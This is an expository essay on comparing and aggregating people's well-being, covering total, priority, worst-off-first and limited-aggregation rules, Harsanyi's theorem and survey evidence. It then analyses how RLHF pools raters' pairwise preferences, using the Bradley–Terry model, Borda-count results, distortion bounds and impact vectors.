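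Plant allows that the scores can still be useful evidence of well-being under any theory, since happy and successful people tend to report high satisfaction. But to use the scores as a common scale, we must make the stronger assumption that a 7 from Ana represents the same level of well-being as a 7 from Ben. To add up changes in the scores, we must also assume that one point represents the same amount of well-being for both.

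These assumptions would fail if people rated their lives against what they thought possible for themselves. Suppose well-being runs from 0 to 100, people report it on a scale from 0 to 10, and Ana, because of her illness, thinks the best life open to her is 40. If she is at 30, she reports 10 × 30/40 = 7.5. Ben, who thinks he could reach 100, is at 50 and reports 5. Ana appears better off than Ben, although she is much worse off. A one-point rise in the reported score represents 4 units of well-being for her and 10 for him. In effect, each of them has applied range scaling to their own life before answering.

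Haybron has also argued that people's overall judgements of their lives are largely arbitrary, because they have no settled way of adding up the good and bad parts. Plant thinks this is no objection to the view that people decide what makes their lives go well, since they may judge their lives however they like. But this arbitrariness is a more serious problem for comparing people's well-being. If Ana judges her life mainly by her health and Ben judges his mainly by his work, equal scores show only that they are equally satisfied by different standards.

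Differences in how people use the scale may matter less in large studies, because they tend to average out between large groups if they are unrelated to which people a policy affects. They won't average out among three people in one building. The managers could ask each resident to rate a few described lives as well as their own, to check whether the three mean similar things by a 5. If Ana gives an 8 to a life that Ben rates at 4, the managers have reason not to take her 7.5 at face value, though they would still have to decide whether she uses the numbers differently from Ben or thinks that life is better than he does.

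## From individual gains and losses to one decision

Suppose the managers have overcome these difficulties and can place every resident on one scale of well-being. They have money for one repair. Curing the damp in Ana's flat would raise her from level 20 to level 30. Replacing the lift would raise each of five top-floor residents from level 60 to level 63. The managers still can't tell which repair to choose, because different aggregation rules give different answers.

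The **total rule**, which utilitarians use, ranks options by the sum of everyone's well-being. The lift adds 15 points and the damp repair adds 10, so the rule ranks the lift higher. It requires only unit comparisons.

The **priority rule** ranks options by the sum of *f*(*w*ᵢ), where *f* rises more slowly as well-being increases, so it favours the worse off. Adler defends it using three conditions. First, moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one must be an improvement if none is lost and their positions are not reversed. Second, people whose well-being is the same in both options must not affect the choice. Third, tiny changes in people's well-being must not cause jumps in the ranking. If *f* is the square root, the damp repair is worth √30 − √20 ≈ 1.005 and the lift is worth 5 × (√63 − √60) ≈ 0.956, so the rule narrowly favours Ana.

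The **worst-off-first rule**, often called maximin, picks the option that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible. The worst-off person is at 30 if the managers cure the damp and at 20 if they replace the lift, so the rule favours curing the damp. Applying it requires comparing only people's levels of well-being, not the sizes of their gains and losses.

**Limited aggregation** adds up smaller claims against a larger one only if each is large enough to be relevant to it. Suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a third as large as the largest claim it competes with. Ana would gain 10 and each top-floor resident would gain 3, so her claim takes priority however many of them there are. This version needs only unit comparisons, but other versions also need level comparisons because they treat a claim as stronger when the person is worse off.

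| Rule | Comparisons needed | Five gain 3 | Six gain 3 | Five gain 3, all levels 100 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Units | Lift | Lift | Lift |
| Priority (square root) | Levels, units and a zero | Damp | Lift | Lift |
| Worst-off-first | Levels | Damp | Damp | Damp |
| Limited aggregation | Units | Damp | Damp | Damp |

Adding a sixth resident on the top floor would reverse the priority rule's answer. The rule gives Ana's claim more weight, but enough other people's claims can still outweigh it.

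Adding 100 to every level leaves all the level and unit comparisons unchanged, but the square-root rule then ranks the lift (0.590) above the damp repair (0.447). The rule therefore needs a meaningful zero, such as the level at which a life is no better for the person than no life at all. Some curves, such as *f*(*w*) = −*e*^(−*w*/50), don't need one, because adding 100 to every level multiplies each term by the same number and so keeps the ranking the same. But with this curve, multiplying every level by ten can change the ranking, which it can't do with the square root.

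### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to favour adding. It has three premises about gambles between outcomes:

1. **Individual consistency.** Each person's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so a utility function *u*ᵢ represents them.
2. **Group consistency.** The preferences of whoever decides for the group meet the same conditions.
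3. **Agreement.** If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the person who decides.

It follows that the decider ranks gambles by the expected value of

*W*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + *c*.

The weights *a*ᵢ are all positive if the decider must also prefer a gamble whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.

Agreement implies that two gambles are equally good for the group if they give each person the same expected utility, so only people's expected utilities can matter. Group consistency implies that an even chance of two outcomes is worth the average of their values. A group value that depends only on the list of utilities, and changes linearly between any two lists, must be a weighted sum of those utilities.

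A curved rule breaks one of the premises. Suppose the managers add the square roots of Ana's and Ben's utilities. They can give both people 25 for certain, or toss a coin that gives both 64 or both 0. Ana and Ben each prefer the toss, because its expected utility is 32. But the managers value the certain option at 5 + 5 = 10 and the toss at (8 + 8)/2 = 8, so they choose the option that both people like less.

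Adler accepts this kind of result. He combines the priority rule with expected utility theory and rejects the principle that a gamble is better whenever it gives everyone better prospects. He can argue that the managers should care how people's lives actually go, not how good their chances looked beforehand. This argument is more convincing when the gamble leaves some people badly off for the sake of others than when everyone wins or loses together.

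The economist Peter Diamond rejected group consistency instead. If Ana and Ben equally need a single dose of medicine, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to Ana. But with equal weights, the expected sum of well-being is the same either way, so Harsanyi's decider must be indifferent.

Someone who accepts all three premises still doesn't know how much Ben's utility counts. The premises include no comparison between his utility and Ana's, so the theorem allows any positive weight on his, and any of the three rules for the hall could still turn out best. Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal, but equal weights have no meaning without a common scale, and he needed extended preferences to construct one.

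Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark raised the deeper objection that these utilities represent only preferences between gambles and may not measure well-being. Suppose Ana is cautious, and is indifferent between level 25 for certain and an even chance of level 0 or level 100. Her utility could then be the square root of her well-being, since the square root of 25 is 5, which is the average of the square roots of 0 and 100. If everyone is equally cautious, a decider who adds utilities is adding square roots of well-being, and will cure the damp. So Harsanyi's formula can describe the priority rule just as well as the total rule.

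Harsanyi needs a further premise to reach utilitarianism, that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it gives that person more expected well-being. The philosopher John Broome has cautiously defended this premise, partly because the size of a benefit may have an exact meaning only through choices between gambles. A desire theorist with no other way to measure benefits has some reason to agree, but a hedonist has less reason to, because a hedonist can appeal to the intensity of experiences.

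### The dispute over numbers

Some philosophers reject adding up different people's gains and losses altogether. Scanlon gives the case of Jones, who has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. The station can save him from an hour of severe pain only by interrupting its broadcast of a football match that a great many people are enjoying. Scanlon thinks the station should help him however many people are watching. His contractualism supports this because only individuals can object to a principle, and no viewer's objection is as strong as Jones's.

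In *Responses*, Parfit argues that this restriction can't be right. Suppose doctors can give one person twenty more years of life, or give five more years to each of a thousand others. If the doctors follow a principle that favours the one, the thousand lose 5,000 years between them. Parfit thinks the thousand could reasonably reject that principle because their claim is stronger when they make it together. Scanlon could reply that no single person would live all 5,000 years. But each of the thousand would live five of them, so this reply doesn't show that a thousand losses matter no more than one.

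Parfit also has a different diagnosis of what goes wrong in utilitarianism. In Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon’s Contractualism*, the mistake is to ignore how benefits are distributed, and adding them up is innocent. His evidence is a pair of cases about Jack, who is 25 and will die at 30 without treatment:

- **Case One.** The others will live to 70 anyway. Doctors can let Jack live to 70 too, or let the others live to 75.
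- **Case Two.** Everyone will die at 30. Doctors can let Jack alone live to 70, or let him and all the others live to 35.

The simplest version of Scanlon's view favours giving Jack his forty years in both cases, however many others there are. Parfit finds this fairly plausible in Case One if there are eight, twelve or even twenty others. He thinks it is clearly false in Case Two if there are a million others, and probably false if there are only six or seven. Each person's possible gain is the same in both cases. The difference is that in Case Two the others are as badly off as Jack.

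The priority rule explains this contrast well. If we measure lifetime well-being by length of life and take its square root, Jack's forty extra years are worth about 2.89. Five extra years are worth 0.44 to someone who would otherwise die at 30, so in Case Two five years each for Jack and six others are enough to outweigh his forty. Five years are worth only 0.29 to someone who would otherwise die at 70, so in Case One ten others are needed to outweigh Jack's gain. To favour Jack over twenty people in Case One, Parfit would need a curve that flattens faster than the square root.

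But distribution doesn't explain the case of Jones. Suppose he has had a very good life and most of the viewers have had hard ones. Under the priority rule, their pleasure then counts for more, and with enough viewers the match goes on. Anyone who still thinks the station should rescue Jones needs some limit on adding up different people's gains.

### Voorhoeve's case for limited aggregation

Scanlon allowed that numbers can matter when one harm is not much smaller than another. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this idea into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim, and the right choice satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims. Mann (2026) describes this kind of view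 as a middle ground between aggregation and non-aggregation.

The main evidence for this view is a pair of judgements. Many people think that preventing enough cases of paraplegia can justify letting one young adult die, but that preventing mild headaches cannot, however many there are. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) reports an online survey in which 64% of 532 respondents made both judgements. Another 31% would save the life in both cases, as the worst-off-first rule requires. Only 4% thought that either enough cases of paraplegia or enough headaches could outweigh the life, which follows from the total rule and standard versions of the priority rule. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve suspects that people interested in the problem were more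 likely to answer. The survey is therefore good evidence that the view appeals to more people than its few published defenders, but weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

Voorhoeve justifies the limit by combining two ways of treating people as equals. We can count every claim of the same strength equally and add them up, or we can compare people one at a time and side with whoever has the most at stake. To combine the two, he asks whether we could sympathise with someone who put her own weaker claim ahead of a stranger's stronger one. We imagine being in her position and caring as much about ourselves, and as little about the stranger, as morality permits. Someone who will otherwise become paraplegic may use his own medicine on himself even if it could save a stranger's life, so paraplegia is relevant to death. A headache isn't relevant to death, because someone may not use the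 medicine to cure his headache when it could save a stranger's life.

This gives a reason for the limit but doesn't settle exactly where it lies. Under the one-third threshold, gains of 3.3 count for nothing against Ana's 10, while three gains of 3.4 outweigh it. It is hard to believe so small a difference matters so much. Moral views about how much people may favour themselves are also vague, so the sympathy test probably makes the boundary blurred rather than arbitrary.

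Daniel Hausman objects that health systems spend a great deal on minor ailments and hardly anyone protests. Voorhoeve answers that a common cold sometimes becomes a dangerous lung infection, and that citizens may be willing to pay more for a system that covers small complaints, in which case treating them takes nothing from the dying. He points to Oregon in 1990, where these explanations were unlikely to apply. Officials ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness for Medicaid, the public programme for poor Americans, put capping teeth ahead of treating life-threatening appendicitis, and the public was outraged. The outrage fits both limited aggregation and a priority rule with a steep enough curve, so it doesn't favour either.

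### Groups, pairs and options

A problem for limited aggregation is that adding a third option can change which of the first two is right. Suppose a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, but a lost finger is too minor to count against a death. If the clinic can prevent only the paraplegia or the lost fingers, it should save the fingers. If saving the dying person is a third option, it should prevent the paraplegia instead, even though the dying person gets nothing in either case.

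Voorhoeve compares this to a promise. You may keep your spare room empty or give it to an asylum seeker, which would be generous but isn't your duty. If you once promised a friend a long stay and he now asks for it, you may no longer keep the room empty, but you may still give it to the asylum seeker. The analogy shows that an option you don't choose, here hosting the friend, can affect whether another option is permissible. It is less clear why the claim of the dying person, whom the clinic isn't going to save, should similarly rule out saving the fingers.

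Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, finds Voorhoeve's kind of reply convincing but thinks that groups with mixed claims create a worse problem. A claim must be large enough relative to another claim, which could be either the strongest one it *competes with* or the strongest one *anywhere in the choice*. He argues that both readings give very counter-intuitive results, as the one-third threshold helps illustrate.

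On the reading where a claim's relevance depends only on the size of the competing claims, adding the same gain to both sides can reverse the decision. Suppose one person would gain 10 and three people on the other side would gain 3.5 each. The three win by 10.5 to 10. Now suppose one more person, who would gain 2, joins each side. The claim added to the first person's side is relevant because the competing claims are only 3.5 each, but the one added to the side of the three is too small to be relevant against a claim of 10. The three now lose by 12 to 10.5.

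On the other reading, a side can lose because someone with more to gain joins it. Suppose six people would gain 2 each and three others would gain 3.5 each. The six win by 12 to 10.5. If someone who would gain 10 joins the six, the original six claims stop being relevant, and that side loses by 10.5 to 10.

The philosopher Joe Horton raised a related objection in 2018. Hart restates it in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* using four harms: death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. Each harm is twice as bad as the next, and a harm is relevant to another if it is at most two steps below it, so a lost finger is irrelevant only to death. The table shows the results when a hospital decides about two groups of patients at a time.

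| One group | Other group | Who should get help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 5 lost limbs | The limbs, since 4 equal a death |
| 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | The fingers, since 400 equal the paraplegia |
| 1 death | 1,000 lost fingers | The dying person |
| 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs | The paraplegia patients |

Now suppose the hospital must choose between two wards. One holds the dying person and the 100 people facing paraplegia, and the other holds the people who would lose limbs or fingers. Some versions of limited aggregation weigh the limbs against the death and the fingers against the paraplegia, and so favour the second ward. But they would favour the dying person if the only other patients were those facing lost fingers. Adding 100 cases of paraplegia to his side and five lost limbs to the other would therefore reverse the decision. Hart agrees with Horton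 that this is unacceptable.

Versions that favour the first ward avoid that result, but they imply that two groups which each lose separately can win together. Hart shows that no version of limited aggregation can avoid this kind of reversal, because the first two rows of the table favour one ward and the last two favour the other. He argues that the reversal isn't devastating, because claims interact, as when a claim against death changes whether a lost finger is relevant. Similarly, two bookends are worth more together than apart, and a football team can lose every comparison between individual players and still win the match.

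The comparison with bookends shows that two things can do together what neither does alone, but it doesn't remove the practical difficulty. When the hospital merges its wards, different people get treatment even though no patient's condition or prospects change. An administrator could therefore determine who gets help by choosing which cases go to the same committee. Horton later extended his attack to risky and repeated decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the extension doesn't depend on risk and that it relies on doubtful principles about choice over time. Wu may be right, but a hospital makes thousands of decisions a year, and its staff need to know which of them to treat as a single decision.

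### Should relevance depend on well-being or urgency?

Voorhoeve asks his readers to consider only health-related well-being, where larger benefits are usually also more urgent, meaning that people have a stronger claim to them by a standard others can accept. In the case of Jones, size and urgency can differ. Suppose an hour of pain lowers his well-being by 12, and missing the match lowers most viewers' well-being by 1 but that of a few devoted fans by 5, because they want so badly to see it. If well-being is satisfied desire and the threshold for relevance is one third, the devoted fans' claims are relevant to his, and three of them together outweigh it. If urgency determines relevance, a claim to watch football is irrelevant to a claim to be spared severe pain, however devoted the fans are.

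The sympathy test seems to support urgency here. A fan who could spare a stranger an hour of agony by switching off her own television surely ought to do it, even if she would mind very much. Voorhoeve's test depends on how much concern for herself is morally permissible, not on her actual feelings, so it already contains a moral standard. But it gives projects more weight than some accounts of urgency do. Ben may spend his own savings on the choir instead of on a stranger's insomnia, which suggests that his claim to the hall is relevant when weighed against Ana's.

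The test also helps with Parfit's Case Two. Five years is an eighth of forty, so a fixed threshold of one third would exclude every claim but Jack's. But a person who will otherwise die at 30 may surely keep a medicine that gives him five more years, even if it would give a stranger forty. So his claim is relevant, and the claims of enough people like him can together outweigh Jack's.

So urgency, or something close to it, is a better test than well-being for deciding which claims to admit. But if the managers admit Ben's claim and then weigh it by how much he wants to sing, his devotion again counts in full and rehearsals win by 8 to 4. To be consistent, a defender of urgency should also use it to set the weights, and must then accept that the rule no longer adds up well-being.

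### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a **utility monster**, a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. The total rule implies that everyone should give up everything to it. The monster must keep gaining a great deal from each further sacrifice, however good its life already is, whereas people usually gain less from an extra pound the richer they are.

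Whether there could be such a being depends on the theory of well-being:

| Theory | What would allow a monster | What would rule one out |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure with no upper limit to its intensity | A limit that holds for every possible mind, not just human ones |
| Desire theory | Comparable desires with no upper limit to their strength | Defining everyone's range of desire as equal |
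| Objective list | Goods that keep adding value without limit | A ceiling on how much each good can add to a life |

Hedonists seem the most vulnerable to the utility monster, since nothing in their theory limits how much well-being one being can have. A desire theorist could use range scaling, but that seems to limit the monster's influence, not its well-being. List theorists have the best prospects, though diminishing returns alone aren't enough. If the value of knowledge is the square root of its quantity, a being that learns fast enough can still gain any amount of well-being. A ceiling is plausible for friendship, which takes time and attention, but less plausible for knowledge.

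In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit doubted that we can imagine a life millions of times better than ours, which weakens our intuitions about the utility monster as evidence. Sen's objection to the total rule doesn't require us to imagine such a life. If Ana has an illness and gets half as much well-being as Ben from each pound, the managers maximise the total by giving her less money than him.

The other rules give different results for the monster. Suppose it is at level 10,000 and wants something from Ana that would lower her from 20 to 10. Under the total rule, the monster gets it if it would gain more than 10. Under the priority rule with square roots, the monster would have to gain more than about 264. Under the worst-off-first rule, no gain to the monster is large enough, but that rule has a problem in the opposite case. If the worst-off person is at level 5 and all the building's money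 would raise him to 5.1, he gets all of it.

Limited aggregation does worst if relevance depends only on the size of the gain. Suppose the monster would gain 40 and a million people like Ana would each lose 10. Each loss is only a quarter of the monster's gain, so none of the losses is relevant and the monster gets its gain, although the total rule would have prevented this. Voorhoeve's rule can avoid this result because it treats claims as stronger when people are worse off. If we measure strength by square roots, the monster's gain is worth 0.20 and each loss is worth 1.31, so the monster's claim isn't relevant. A defender of urgency reaches the same answer more directly, since a being at level 10,000 doesn't urgently need anything.

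### Asking people which rule they prefer

Philosophers disagree about how much priority the worse off should have, so one could ask the public. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) did this in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*. They recruited 300 people in the UK through an online panel, with quotas for age, sex and party support, and kept 297 responses. Participants saw descriptions of five lives, which they typically rated at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10 for life satisfaction. As patients, they then chose between a guaranteed life and a treatment that might leave them better or worse off. As policymakers, they chose between the same life for everyone and a policy that would help some people and harm others. They knew that the policy would affect them too, but not whether it would help or harm them.

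The chance of the worse result started at one in two and fell in steps, to as low as one in a million, until the participant accepted. The researchers used the chance at which each person accepted to calculate how heavily that person weighed a loss compared with an equally long step up the list of lives. A value of 1 means the person weighed the two equally. In choices that involved no risk of death, the median was 2.2 for personal risks and 4.0 for policies. On this measure, 79% were averse to personal risk, 87% were averse to inequality, and 73% were more averse to inequality than to risk.

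These estimates are less precise than they look. In the policy choice between a life rated 6 for everyone and a mixture of 8s and 4s, the median weight was 6.1, which means only that the typical participant refused the mixture when one person in five would get the 4 and accepted it when one in ten would. The refusal is still striking, because the refused mixture averaged 7.2 and this participant gave up 1.2 points of average satisfaction to avoid leaving a fifth of the population at 4.

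Cooper and colleagues also calculated what level of satisfaction, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual spread in the UK, where the average is 7.45. Using participants' average utilities, they got 6.99 from the personal choices and 6.53 from the policy choices. Using the median curves, they got 6.80 and 5.69. The average utilities depend on variance scaling, which has limits as a measure of well-being. The results also depend on how people treat small probabilities. If participants overweighted them as much as the typical person in an earlier experiment, the results would be 0.30 to 0.74 points below 7.45 instead of 0.46 to 1.76. This correction is a guess, because nobody has measured such overweighting for chances below one in a hundred.

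Aversion to inequality had almost no correlation with political views (−0.05). Given the sample size, a strong link is unlikely, but a weak one is possible. About 17% of participants didn't finish all the choices, and some of them said they were uncomfortable deciding for others or making choices about death. The estimates may leave out some of the people who object most to such trade-offs.

A participant who refuses the mixture of 8s and 4s might still accept the total rule and think that falling from 6 to 4 reduces well-being more than rising from 6 to 8 increases it, so the results don't establish public support for the priority rule. Sen and Weymark found the same problem in Harsanyi's theorem, since a curve drawn from choices between gambles doesn't separate the size of a benefit from the importance of who gets it. The gap between the personal and policy choices suggests that something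 besides personal caution influenced the answers. That could be concern for the worse off, but Cooper and colleagues mention that it could also be a habit of taking extra care with other people's lives or uncertainty about what those people would want.

The preferences give a government a reason not to treat average life satisfaction as a neutral measure, because most participants rejected the trade-offs it implies. They could also help officials choose among morally defensible rules, where it matters that citizens can accept the choice. They can't show that a rule is correct, since most people could be wrong about how much the worse off should count, and they give the 13% who weren't averse to inequality no reason to change their minds. A majority's willingness to accept a trade-off wouldn't entitle a government to violate someone's rights either. Cooper and colleagues also hold that human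 rights and the limits on a democratic government's powers apply regardless of the result of a utility calculation.

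## How AI systems with many users combine their interests

A government that used such a survey would at least know which rule it was applying. Companies that train AI chatbots also combine many people's preferences, but their usual method, **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF), doesn't require anyone to choose a rule. People read two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers pool these choices to fit a *reward function*, which gives every answer a single score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

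The fitting step is what combines people's preferences. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of noisy choice. If answer A is worth *d* more units of utility to someone than answer B, she picks A with probability

σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)).

Suppose two users favour A by 1.5 units each and a third favours B by 5, on a scale we assume is the same for all three. The first two each pick A with probability 0.818, and the third picks it with probability 0.007, for an average of 0.55. Since the reward function has only one score for each answer, the best fit scores A about 0.19 higher than B. But B has the higher total utility, because the third user's 5 units outweigh the other two users' combined 3.

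Option B would still lose if the third user cared ten times as much. She already picks B more than 99% of the time, so raising her stake from 5 to 50 lowers the average probability of choosing A only from 0.547 to 0.545. When preferences are strong, pooling choices is more like counting votes. If all three stakes were a tenth as large, the average would be 0.48 and B would win. Small differences in utility change the probability of a choice almost in proportion, so the pooled choices would partly reflect how much people care.

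Pooled comparisons would also favor rehearsals in the dispute over the hall, whichever measure is used. The residents would pick quiet with an average probability of 0.44 on the pleasure figures and 0.42 on the figures for strength of desire. This result is odd because one measure's total favors quiet and the other's favors rehearsals.

### The voting rule behind the reward

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard preference learning, which trains a model on raters' choices between pairs of answers, ranks answers by a version of the *Borda count*, a voting rule. If raters see every pair equally often, an answer's rank depends on how often, on average, people prefer it to each of the other answers.

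The result can therefore depend on an answer that nobody likes best. Suppose three users rank A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third, and all five always choose according to their rankings. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward. Without C, A would win. The three users who prefer A can also gain by pretending to like C more than B, which lowers B's average to 40% and puts A first.

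Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for most users but badly harms the students who need the grant.

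Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by average utility from anonymous comparisons alone, however many it has. Developers could instead ask people for numerical utilities and average those, but this would require a common scale and give a great deal of influence to anyone with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues recognise that this influence could be dangerous.

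Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judged reward learning by the standards economists apply to voting rules, and showed that the Bradley–Terry model and broad generalisations of it fail basic ones. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes two standards that can fail when the reward must be a linear function of an answer's features, the Pareto principle and pairwise majority consistency. Pairwise majority consistency requires the ranking to agree with the majority on every pair of answers whenever a single ranking can do so. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a training algorithm that violates both standards less often.

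Meeting these standards wouldn't help the user who favours B by 5, though. With only two answers, majority consistency *requires* A to win.

### How much welfare pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose. A method's **distortion** is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a user picks A over B with probability σ(β × (utility of A − utility of B)), where a higher β means that choices follow utilities more closely.

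If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + *e*^(−β))/(1 − *e*^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. Suppose β is 5. A fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.2, against 0.08 for any other. But it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because a few users nearly always pick it and many users slightly prefer something else. Comparisons between the other answers are also even. A developer with unlimited data would see only coin tosses, and couldn't tell which answer was two and a half times as good as the rest.

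The table gives the bounds when developers may move the chatbot as far as they like from its original behaviour.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Distortion that RLHF can't exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

In practice, developers keep the trained chatbot close to the original one, and RLHF can then do far worse. Suppose β is 10 and there are three answers. Nearly everyone values *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0, but one user in 5,000 values *b* at 1 and the others at 0. Raters nearly always compare *a* and *b* with *c*, and hardly ever with each other. Both lose to *c* nearly every time, but *b* loses slightly less often because a few users prefer it to *c*, so it gets a higher reward than *a*. If the original chatbot almost never gives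 answer *c*, and training can't make *c* much more common, RLHF will favour *b* over *a*, even though *b*'s average utility is a five-hundredth of *a*'s.

This example needs extreme proportions, and the bounds describe worst cases, not typical chatbots. But they show that the loss can occur even with plenty of data and careful raters. Gölz and colleagues prove that a different method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion even when the chatbot must stay close to the original. The method selects a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats on average. But for the three users it also picks A, because A wins more than half of the comparisons.

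Giving people different answers can remove some of the conflict. If half of the users value only A and half value only B, any single policy satisfies half of them on average, but a chatbot that can tell the groups apart can satisfy everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the guarantee from the whole population to each of several overlapping groups. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. For the group that fared worst, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Giving different answers is useful for recommending coffee or explaining college aid, but it doesn't help with a shared hall or a single kidney, where the same decision applies to everyone.

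### Describing a system by its effects on each person

For shared decisions, the designer needs to know how each possible policy would affect each person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) provides a compact way to calculate this. It describes each option by a list of features and assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. If θₙ is the list of person *n*'s weights, and α is the first option's features minus the second's, then the first option is worth α·θₙ more to that person than the second.

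A system that picks the first option with probability *p* has the **impact vector**

ψ = average of α × (*p* − ½),

where the average covers all the choices the system will face. Person *n*'s welfare is then θₙ·ψ, measured relative to a system that tosses a coin every time. Welfare is a linear function of the impact vector, and the possible impact vectors form a convex shape with flat sides, so standard methods can find the best one.

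Suppose the hall's management system makes two kinds of decision equally often, between a quieter and a noisier evening and between a warmer and a cooler stairwell. Each changes one feature by one unit. Ana's weights are 6 for quiet and 2 for warmth, and Ben's are −3 and 2. If the system always chose quiet and warmth, the impact vector would be (¼, ¼). Ana's welfare would be 6 × ¼ + 2 × ¼ = 2, and Ben's would be −3 × ¼ + 2 × ¼ = −0.25. Different aims give different policies:

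| Aim or method | Chance of quiet | Chance of warmth | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Largest total with nobody below 0 | 5/6 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Highest minimum | ½ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pooled comparisons | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Maximising the total leaves Ben worse off than coin tosses would. A designer can prevent this by setting a floor on each person's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this gives the same result as maximising a weighted total that gives extra weight to the people the floor protects. In this example, a floor of 0 is equivalent to counting Ben's interests twice. At that weight, the gains and losses from quiet are equal, and the floor sets the chance of quiet at 5/6.

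The last row assumes that the system reproduces the average probabilities in its training data, as in Wojtowicz and colleagues' model of RLHF, instead of always choosing the option with the higher reward. Ana and Ben both do worse than under the highest minimum. Both prefer the warmer stairwell, but each would pick the cooler one by mistake 12% of the time, and the system copies their mistakes.

In this framework, "the worst off" means the person who gains least from the system, who may not be the person with the worst life. Choosing the highest minimum gain lowers Ana's gain from 2 to 0.5 for Ben's sake, even if she is ill and far worse off than him overall. To prioritize the worse off in the usual sense, the designer would have to add information about each person's level of well-being.

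The framework also doesn't determine how to compare Ana's gain with Ben's. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate each person's weights from that person's own choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which measures utility by how consistently the person chooses. Someone who picks the quieter option 90% of the time gets a utility difference of 2.2, and someone who picks it 99% of the time gets 4.6. The second person may care twice as much, or may just have read the questions more carefully. The designer must also decide how much each person counts in the total. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem in support of a weighted sum but leave open who should set those weights.

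### Four sets of human choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the framework to four existing sets of choices. The table shows what share of the largest possible total is lost when a lottery picks a respondent at random for each question and follows that person's preference. The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on the larger and smaller sides of a question, averaged across questions.

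| Choices | Respondents | Welfare lost by the lottery | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 77 (fit check) | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 2,387 | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Who receives donated food | 19 | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 200 (fit check) | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The kidney and trolley counts come from a separate check of the fit between weighted sums and people's choices, so they may not match the samples behind the welfare figures. In that check, a more flexible model predicted choices clearly better only for kidneys, and ignoring that improvement lowered welfare by about 1%.

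The lottery loses less when people agree more, though four data sets are too few to show how closely the two are related. Its losses are also not direct measurements of RLHF, because pooled training matches the lottery only if respondents choose without noise, each has the same influence on every question, and the training questions resemble those the system will later face.

On the chatbot answers, some respondents did worse than they would have under random choice, whether the system maximised the total, used RLHF or followed the lottery. Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and stricter floors lowered it more. Protecting a small number of people accounted for most of the drop in average welfare. Knowing this helps a designer, but it doesn't settle whether the protection is worthwhile, because the people whose protection most lowers the average may have unusual tastes,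 or they may be the ones with most to lose.

### Raters and the people affected

In the kidney data, respondents choose between two other people who need a transplant. The 15.7% loss therefore measures how much less closely the decisions match respondents' views about who should get a kidney, not years of life or any other outcome for patients. A floor limits how many decisions a respondent disagrees with, but it doesn't help a patient who never gets a kidney. In the trolley problems, respondents also judge what should happen to other people. The food data come from stakeholders in a food-rescue programme, who may have interests of their own in the outcome as well as views about fairness.

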